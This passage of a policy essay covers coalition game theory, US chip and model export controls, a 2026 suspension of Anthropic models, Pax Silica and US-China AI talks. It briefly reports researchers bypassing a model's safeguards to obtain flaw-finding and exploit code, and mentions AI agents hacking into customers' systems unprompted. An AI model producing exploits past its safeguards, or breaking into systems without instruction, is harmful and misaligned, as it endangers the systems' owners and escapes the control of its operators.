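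Even the small groups that hold together in this model achieve little. A group of three raises total effort only from 10 to 16, while full cooperation would raise it to 100. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) lets countries form several groups at once and finds that they form five pairs, which together make a fifth of the best possible effort.

The limit of three depends on the formulas assumed for the gains and losses from cooperating. In Barrett's version, countries only choose whether to cooperate, and the largest stable number is 2 in one example and 150 in another. In the second example, each country that cooperates loses 149 and gives every country, itself included, a gain of 1. If all 150 cooperate, each is better off by 1. If one leaves, the remaining 149 only break even, so they would lose nothing by giving up, and their threat to do so is credible. When cooperation is worth much more,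 the others would continue without a country that left, and any country considering leaving knows this. Barrett concludes that the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

He also tested whether better compliance would help, by assuming that countries always keep the treaties they sign. The assumption makes no difference when the cost of cooperating does not depend on how many others cooperate. A treaty that deters members from leaving already deters them from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is stop contributing, which it could also do by leaving.

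### Asking for less

Real treaties often have far more than three members. One reason, which Harstad takes from earlier work by Finus and Maus, is that modest terms attract more countries. In the ten-country example, suppose the treaty requires only 30 percent of the effort that would be best for the members jointly. Ten members then contribute 3 each and earn 25.5 each. If one left, the other nine would cut their contributions to 2.7 each and the country that left would earn 24.8, so no country gains by leaving. The broad, shallow treaty produces 30 units of effort, nearly twice as much as the narrow, demanding one.

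That argument supports a broad coalition where even weak obligations do some good. Incident reporting is probably like this, since a weak duty in many countries would still produce some reports. Safety testing may be different, because a test too lenient to catch a dangerous model is nearly useless however many governments require it. Terms can also become so shallow that they require nothing. Roberts and colleagues point out that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, although the EU and China draw opposite conclusions from it about facial recognition.

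Harstad offers another explanation, based on how long treaties last. If a country stays out, the others can sign a short agreement and hope that it joins the next one. But countries invest less in new technology before a renegotiation, because those that have already invested will face pressure to accept tougher terms. The lower investment also hurts the country that stayed out, so it gains less from free-riding and a larger group can remain stable.

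### Penalties on outsiders

Nordhaus proposed penalising countries that stay out. In the ten-country example, a penalty of 31.5 reduces the payoff for leaving from 81.5 to 50, exactly what a member earns, so no country gains by leaving. Each of the nine remaining members has to impose 3.5. If each member imposes that amount, a club could start small and grow, because at every size the combined penalty is at least as large as the gain from staying out.

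Nordhaus suggested that members of a climate agreement charge a uniform tariff of perhaps 2 percent on everything they import from non-members. He estimated that the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out. Unlike most sanctions, which hurt both sides, a tariff benefits the countries that charge it, within limits.

According to Nordhaus, a successful club must be able to exclude outsiders at little cost to its members, and an AI club may not meet that condition. A country that refuses to sell advanced chips costs its own companies revenue. Withholding early access to models costs less, but early access loses value once outsiders can download models that are nearly as good. An AI club could use ordinary tariffs instead, though Falkner doubts that powerful outsiders would give in to them. When the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, the United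 States, China and India fought the plan. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions met no such challenge, partly because all the major economies had accepted the treaty.

A penalty strong enough to stop free-riding can also force a country to accept terms it considers unfair. This does not matter in the model, because all ten countries are identical and want the same treaty, but India's complaint is about a world where countries differ and want different treaties.

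### Why one outsider can matter more in AI

The ten-country model misses two important features of AI: countries are very unequal, and their efforts do not simply add up. If the United States and China kept building more powerful models, the frontier would advance almost as fast even if the other 191 countries held back. Inequality does not make large groups easier to hold together. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) gave a similar model two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that the stable groups were still very small.

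In the model, a country that leaves takes away its own contribution, but the other nine still do some good. By contrast, a capable country that leaves an agreement to withhold a dangerous AI system and then releases one can undo everyone else's restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition to stop developers from building AI far beyond human ability, but acknowledges that inspections cannot stop a country that breaks the rules openly. The coalition would have to deny that country the technology and put pressure on it, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions.

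A country that deserts an agreement may also suffer from the disaster, which can reverse Barrett's pessimistic result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed speed. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are possible, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint becomes easier as the risk rises because a company that races endangers itself.

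The model gives a condition for when two evenly matched companies do at least as well by keeping pace with safety research as by racing. The yearly risk of disaster from racing must be at least (1 − *g*) times the rate at which joint progress at full speed raises their profits, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If safety research moves at half that speed and joint progress at full speed raises profits by 20 percent a year, the risk must be at least 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

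Those two countries may judge the danger differently, though, and they are not evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that each choose either to pause or to race and accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. At some levels of perceived harm, however, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. At others, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

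Trust depends on what each side can see, so compliance matters more here than in Barrett's model. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the problem grows during a pause, because the pause holds the frontier fixed while chips accumulate. A secret project then needs less time to reach the frontier, and the other side has less time to react. In one of Gan's examples, two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months.

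All three models have only two players. They are useful for understanding the two countries that matter most, but they cannot show whether a coalition of other countries would make a deal between those two easier or harder.

### Matching members to tasks

Economists who study public goods ask whose effort determines the result, and the answer is a better guide to membership than any magic number.

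Limits on dangerous frontier models can work only if every state whose companies can build them takes part. There are currently few such states, but they include rivals, so a group of close allies would be ineffective. Adding a hundred countries that cannot build such models would not make up for the rivals' absence, although some of those countries may control chips or markets that give them influence over the states that can.

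Other tasks depend on the weakest state. If several countries host copies of a closed model's weights, a thief needs to break into only the worst-guarded data centre. Smugglers of restricted chips will look for the port with the laxest inspections. Spending more in the best-protected country therefore does little good. States are also less tempted to free-ride, because a state that neglects its part reduces its own protection too. Those that fall short usually lack money or skill. These tasks need wide membership, and the richer members probably have to pay for the poorer ones.

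One good provider can do some tasks for everyone. A single institute can devise a reliable test for a dangerous capability, and one team can write a software patch that the whole world installs. A large negotiation would only slow this work down. Wider participation helps afterwards, when other governments have to decide whether to trust the result. That is a good reason for 28 countries to nominate experts to a scientific report, even though a much smaller team could have written it.

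Klein and Patrick, at the Carnegie Endowment, also favour varying membership by task. They divide AI governance into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. Companies and civil society would have formal seats in some bodies. But these functions are too broad to determine membership on their own. Collective security includes both limiting frontier models, which requires the cooperation of the few states that can build them, and protecting model weights, which requires that of every state hosting a copy.

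### One institution or several

Different memberships suggest several institutions, but that has costs too. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to weigh this approach against a single central body. A central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work. But it could be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation, the same trade-off as in the ten-country example. They thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

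Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen existing institutions and the links between them. They also suggest that agreement among China, the EU and the United States may be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few places can develop and regulate AI. Although such an agreement would involve only three parties, Roberts and colleagues found little consensus among them in 2024 on what to do.

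Separate institutions have a further disadvantage for countries that do not build frontier models. India or Indonesia may have little to offer in talks about limits on frontier models but a lot in talks about market access or chip smuggling. In a single negotiation, either country could trade its help on one subject for a say on another. That trade is much harder if each subject has its own forum, attended only by the most relevant countries.

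## How leading countries set terms by controlling chips and models

A state that controls the supply of something other states need can set terms without bargaining, because they must accept its conditions of sale or go without. The United States has done this with advanced AI chips since 2022, and it did the same with AI models for 18 days in June 2026.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

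A few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest patterns onto silicon, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. American companies supply much of the other equipment and the design software. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes ASML as a bottleneck but argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

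An ordinary export ban covers goods that leave a country's territory, so it would miss chips that go straight from Taiwan to China. The US Commerce Department's foreign direct product rule extends American export law to chips made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment, which includes nearly every advanced chip. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to ship such a chip to a restricted Chinese customer, although neither company is American. If it ships without one, it risks fines and the loss of tools it cannot replace. When Washington extended the rule to cover more of Huawei's chips in 2020, TSMC stopped taking new orders from the company, one of its largest customers.

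The United States still needed consent from some countries. It spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to add their own controls on chipmaking machines, which they did in 2023. Both countries controlled a bottleneck in chip production, and the United States did not negotiate this way with countries that only buy chips.

A licence can also carry conditions for the buyer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each for up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to keep its American suppliers.

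China has tried the same method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. That November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

### The tier rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set conditions for chip buyers everywhere by sorting countries into tiers.

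| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Singapore, Israel and Poland | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, by default |
| Third | About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Almost none |

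A second-tier government could double its country's chip allowance by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. The rule therefore made greater access depend partly on countries changing their own laws. Companies that met US security standards could also buy more. Other countries had no vote on their tier, and the rule put European Union members in different tiers.

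In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The Commerce Department promised a formal repeal and a replacement. However, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (June 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, still described the position as a policy of non-enforcement. A later government could reverse such a policy more easily than a repeal.

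Without the tiers, licensing rules from 2022 and 2023 govern chip exports. Sellers need a licence to export to China, to more than 40 other countries from which buyers might divert chips to China, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it wants delivery. Washington has varied how strictly it applies these rules. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. CNA reported that Washington had added new restrictions by November. A buyer planning a data centre several years ahead would have had to guess at these changes.

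### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive computer security, through its Project Glasswing programme.

In a letter received on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models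 off for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. If it is correct, though, the order denied British and Japanese users an ability they could still get from a Chinese company.

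The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without first publishing a general rule or consulting anyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that carry an unacceptable risk of ending up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

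Mayer Brown considered this use of both powers new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed he already had. There was also no precedent for using the military intelligence provision against every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority.

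The claim about remote access matters most for other countries. If sending a question to a model on an American server counts as an export, the US government can regulate every foreign user of an American AI service without controlling any chips abroad.

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and the exemption covered their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved.

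On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so the partners could test these models before a broad release.

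One government obtained testing, a reporting duty and a credible penalty in under three weeks, none of which the 28 countries at Bletchley had imposed on anyone. But reports of malicious activity would go to Washington, and the agreement gave other governments no right to see them.

### What allies asked for in Evian and Sydney

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and hospitals were piloting. In Europe, politicians from rival parties called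 for more independence, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still shut off. Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that this was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. The National reported that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the US government.

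The summit's official text on the economy, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), does not mention the scheme. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI further, and their cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". They also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but the passage is about energy.

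In his closing remarks, Macron described a more ambitious plan (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*), a platform on which several democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learn about security. He said the leaders had agreed on this and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. The platform would exclude China because it was partly intended to keep the models away from authoritarian governments. India and Brazil attended the Evian summit as guests and joined the discussion of AI, but Macron did not say whether they would belong to the platform.

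In August, the home affairs and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney and committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the communiqué published in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for additional government scrutiny. If they agree on a list, it could become a shared threshold for that scrutiny. The communiqué sets no deadline for access and does not oblige the United States to warn the other four countries before cutting them off from models.

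### Pax Silica and the export programme

The United States has also built a larger group, Pax Silica, around the supply chain. It began in December 2025, when the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed a declaration in Washington. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

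India joined Pax Silica in February. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed other members as of 25 June: Argentina, Costa Rica, the EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. Decode39's *Italy signs the Pax Silica declaration* reported that Italy has also signed. Singapore and Israel, which the Biden administration had put in its second tier, were founders of the group.

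Pax Silica comes close to a broad coalition in the number and geographic spread of its members, but the United States started it and chose its purpose, which is to reduce dependence on China. According to Brussels Report (2026), Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, called it a grouping "purpose-built to manage the AI economy" and presented it as part of an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact.

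Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, calls the Pax Silica Declaration non-binding. In the text, published by the Australian Department of Industry as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories intend to cooperate on screening investments and on enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology. They will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and chips to models and applications. The declaration creates no voting procedure and no body to settle disputes.

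The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) deals more directly with regulation. Its signatories support "pro-innovation" rules and plan to explore exporting their AI technology jointly. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. That description goes further than the statement's wording, and Estonia signed even though it is already bound by the EU's AI Act.

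Some partners still worry about their independence. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* notes that France had called the pact colonisation. In the Philippines, critics feared that a joint industrial hub could weaken the country's jurisdiction over its territory. Helberg responded to this concern in an interview described in Seth's *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (2026).

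Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of American firms propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The packages must comply with US export controls. A buyer gets a complete system and perhaps cheaper finance, but becomes more exposed to later changes in American licensing.

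### The argument for a lead held by democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known argument for this route in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Its lead would give it military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its rivals were better off joining. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

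This is a club like the one Nordhaus proposed, except that members get access to AI instead of freedom from tariffs. It assumes that the members have a large lead, can keep it, and can be trusted with it. Amodei's company also stands to gain from such a policy, since its main foreign competitors are Chinese.

The evidence on the democracies' lead is mixed. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity in July 2026 is consistent with the chip controls working, though a sudden surge in demand could also have caused it. Having less computing capacity would handicap China in a military or economic contest. But the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American one on sale, so the democracies would have little time to use their lead in negotiations.

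The argument that leading countries can act faster is much better supported. Anthropic removed the models soon after the letter arrived, while the G7 leaders met days later and agreed mainly to hold more talks. If a model did pose an immediate danger, no assembly of 28 countries could respond that fast.

Security is harder to judge because the government did not publish its evidence. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department agreed by the end of June that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The order led Anthropic to add a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. But if the old safeguards were already so strong, a private warning might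 have achieved as much.

### Arbitrary orders and unconsulted allies

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that critics said the letter to Anthropic amounted to licensing. The administration was also in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order to Anthropic was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), he found it absurd that a government in favour of selling advanced chips to China wanted to keep Britain from using American models.

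Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, told the company's defenders that if you describe your product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". He may be right about the motive, but the order is still a problem for other countries. They could not have predicted it from any published rule, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, according to Anthropic, it could reproduce the same exploit.

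Cutting off customers also gives them a reason to find other suppliers. Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, compares the order to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year, which sent European customers looking for local alternatives (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). He counts 46 countries spending public money on about 135 projects to build their own AI. Much of this effort began before the order, though. On 3 June, nine days earlier, the European Commission published its plan to reduce dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and AI (Fortune 2026).

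The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). It signed even though Washington was still barring Europeans from Fable 5 that day, which suggests it felt it had little choice. An ally can deepen a dependence it resents because its companies need chips now and a domestic substitute takes years to build.

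The objection about consultation has the clearest evidence behind it. By 12 June, Britain, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and India had all signed a declaration in which the United States promised to try to give trusted partners access to its technology. The order still treated their citizens exactly like China's, and membership of a US-led group gave these countries neither an exemption nor a recorded right to be heard. Two weeks later, the first partners to get Mythos 5 back were American.

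Kerry wants Washington to review leading models with its G7 partners and through the international network of AI safety institutes, which would slow some decisions. Requiring Washington to notify allies within a day or two of an emergency order, and to hear from them before extending it, would cause much less delay. It would also have given Britain or Japan a chance to argue for an exemption while the models were off.

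## Agreements between the United States and China alone

Export controls give the US government power over countries that buy American technology, but much less over Chinese developers, who can publish a model without asking anyone outside China. If the US government wants those developers to test their models or withhold some from release, it needs the Chinese government's agreement, which it could seek without involving any other country.

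### Why two countries might be enough

The United States and China build nearly all frontier models. If both governments made their developers test for dangerous capabilities and hold back any model that failed, the rule would cover almost all frontier models. Agreeing on it would also take only one negotiation between two parties.

A joint deal would answer a common argument against slowing down, that the other side would carry on. In September President Trump played down the need for checks on AI because he worried about ceding America's edge over China, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). If Chinese developers accepted the same limits, American ones would not lose ground by keeping to them. The game-theory models of a two-country race give this some support because they include cases where each side would pause if it trusted the other to do the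 same. Beijing might be harder to persuade, because a mutual pause would keep it in second place.

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former US officials see a more self-interested reason to talk, which is that the talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington would gain this insight even without a deal, although Chinese officials who suspect the motive will presumably say less.

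Even a strict deal would come too late for open-weight models that are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What carries over from the Cold War

Supporters of a two-power deal point to the United States and the Soviet Union, which together held well over nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads and limited them mostly through bilateral agreements. The two governments began by improving communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive, so the following year they set up a direct teletype link. In 1971 each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could check by satellite. Inspectors began visiting the other side's missile bases only in 1988, under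 a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

Limits like those in SALT I would be hard to apply to AI. The two governments owned the missiles and could order their removal, but private companies develop frontier models. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported that American developers submit new models for government review only voluntarily, and that Senate efforts to regulate AI had stalled by late September. An American promise that every developer will test its models would therefore depend on the developers' goodwill, or on emergency powers like those the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Beijing already has binding rules for chatbots and could probably keep a similar promise more easily.

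Destroying AI models is also harder to verify than destroying missiles, because software can be copied. A company can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive in another city.

Verification is the hardest part of an AI agreement between the United States and China. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors who got close enough to find out might also learn how the model works. According to an article on the website China-US Focus, a formal AI treaty is unlikely soon, and parallel statements by the two governments would be difficult to verify and enforce.

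The early agreements on communication are a better precedent, because a country can benefit from a warning without inspecting anything. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese bank without being told to. (OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported agents hacking into customers' systems this way.) Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt message from the US government, identifying the model and describing how to block it, would give them another explanation. They would still have to decide whether to believe it, and the US government would have to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival.

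Several specialists recommend keeping U.S.-China talks on AI narrow. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such channels last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, oppose an arms-control-style deal. They want the two sides to exchange technical practices on problems like cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Such talks would be easier to keep going, but they would not limit what either country builds.

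### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California the previous November (see the American account, The White House, 2024). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the United States treated the talks as a specialised channel for security and technology, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* reported that China also said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

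The talks then stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute this to the make-up of the delegations. The website Aesop Academy (2026) attributes it partly to China's decision to assign the talks to its foreign ministry instead of technical regulators.

Biden and Xi reached one understanding, in Lima on 16 November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. It is not binding, and neither side offered a way to check it. It also required little of them, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision.

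Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The new dialogue has met at least once. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

When Xi's state visit to Washington ended, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and expected it "in" November. The American name is misleading because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability,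 while Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. However, the Chinese list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses only "AI".

Both texts say the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. The agreement contains no thresholds, required tests, access conditions or penalties. The incident channel could become a reporting duty, but the governments have not published the details that would make it one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in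 November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In 1971, by contrast, the Americans and Soviets described the kind of incident that called for a warning.

American officials also disagreed in public about the purpose of the talks. On 29 September, four days after the state visit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. But on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the channel, said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

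### Minimum guardrails in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, describes an agreement to work out joint safety measures. On that reading, the leaders agreed to look for guardrails but have not yet chosen any.

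Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi had said something similar in Washington in September, so his Shenzhen remarks do not show that he accepted anything new.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would violate the first version, but perhaps not the second.

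Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 understanding, which was only about nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke of humans being involved, which is weaker than the human control Biden and Xi spoke of. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a screen is involved but has little control. Bessent's version would also be very difficult to verify, since a software update could remove the need for the officer's approval without any visible change from outside. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The detailed wording is Bessent's, and Xi's general call for human control does not confirm it.

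It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count that meeting as the November round.

### Risks for everyone else

Two governments can agree on how much risk to accept without consulting the other countries that would share it. The incident channel also leaves out other countries, on a smaller scale. If an American model broke into hospital computers in Indonesia, the published agreement would not oblige the United States or China to warn Indonesia. Pakistan has already warned about gatekeeping in AI.

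The deal also depends on the wider relationship between the two countries. The first session took place within trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls again. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which gives little assurance about relations under their successors.

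In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military talks, including the maritime meetings that Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model. If China sees the AI dialogue as it saw the climate talks, it could suspend that dialogue too.

Hostility does not always end cooperation, though. President Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet supply ships used. Brookings (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that mutual interest has sustained its dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and security through periods of tension, even without much trust. That dialogue is unofficial, so letting it continue is less embarrassing for governments. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the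 emphasis on working-level contacts in September suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

### A deal to protect the lead

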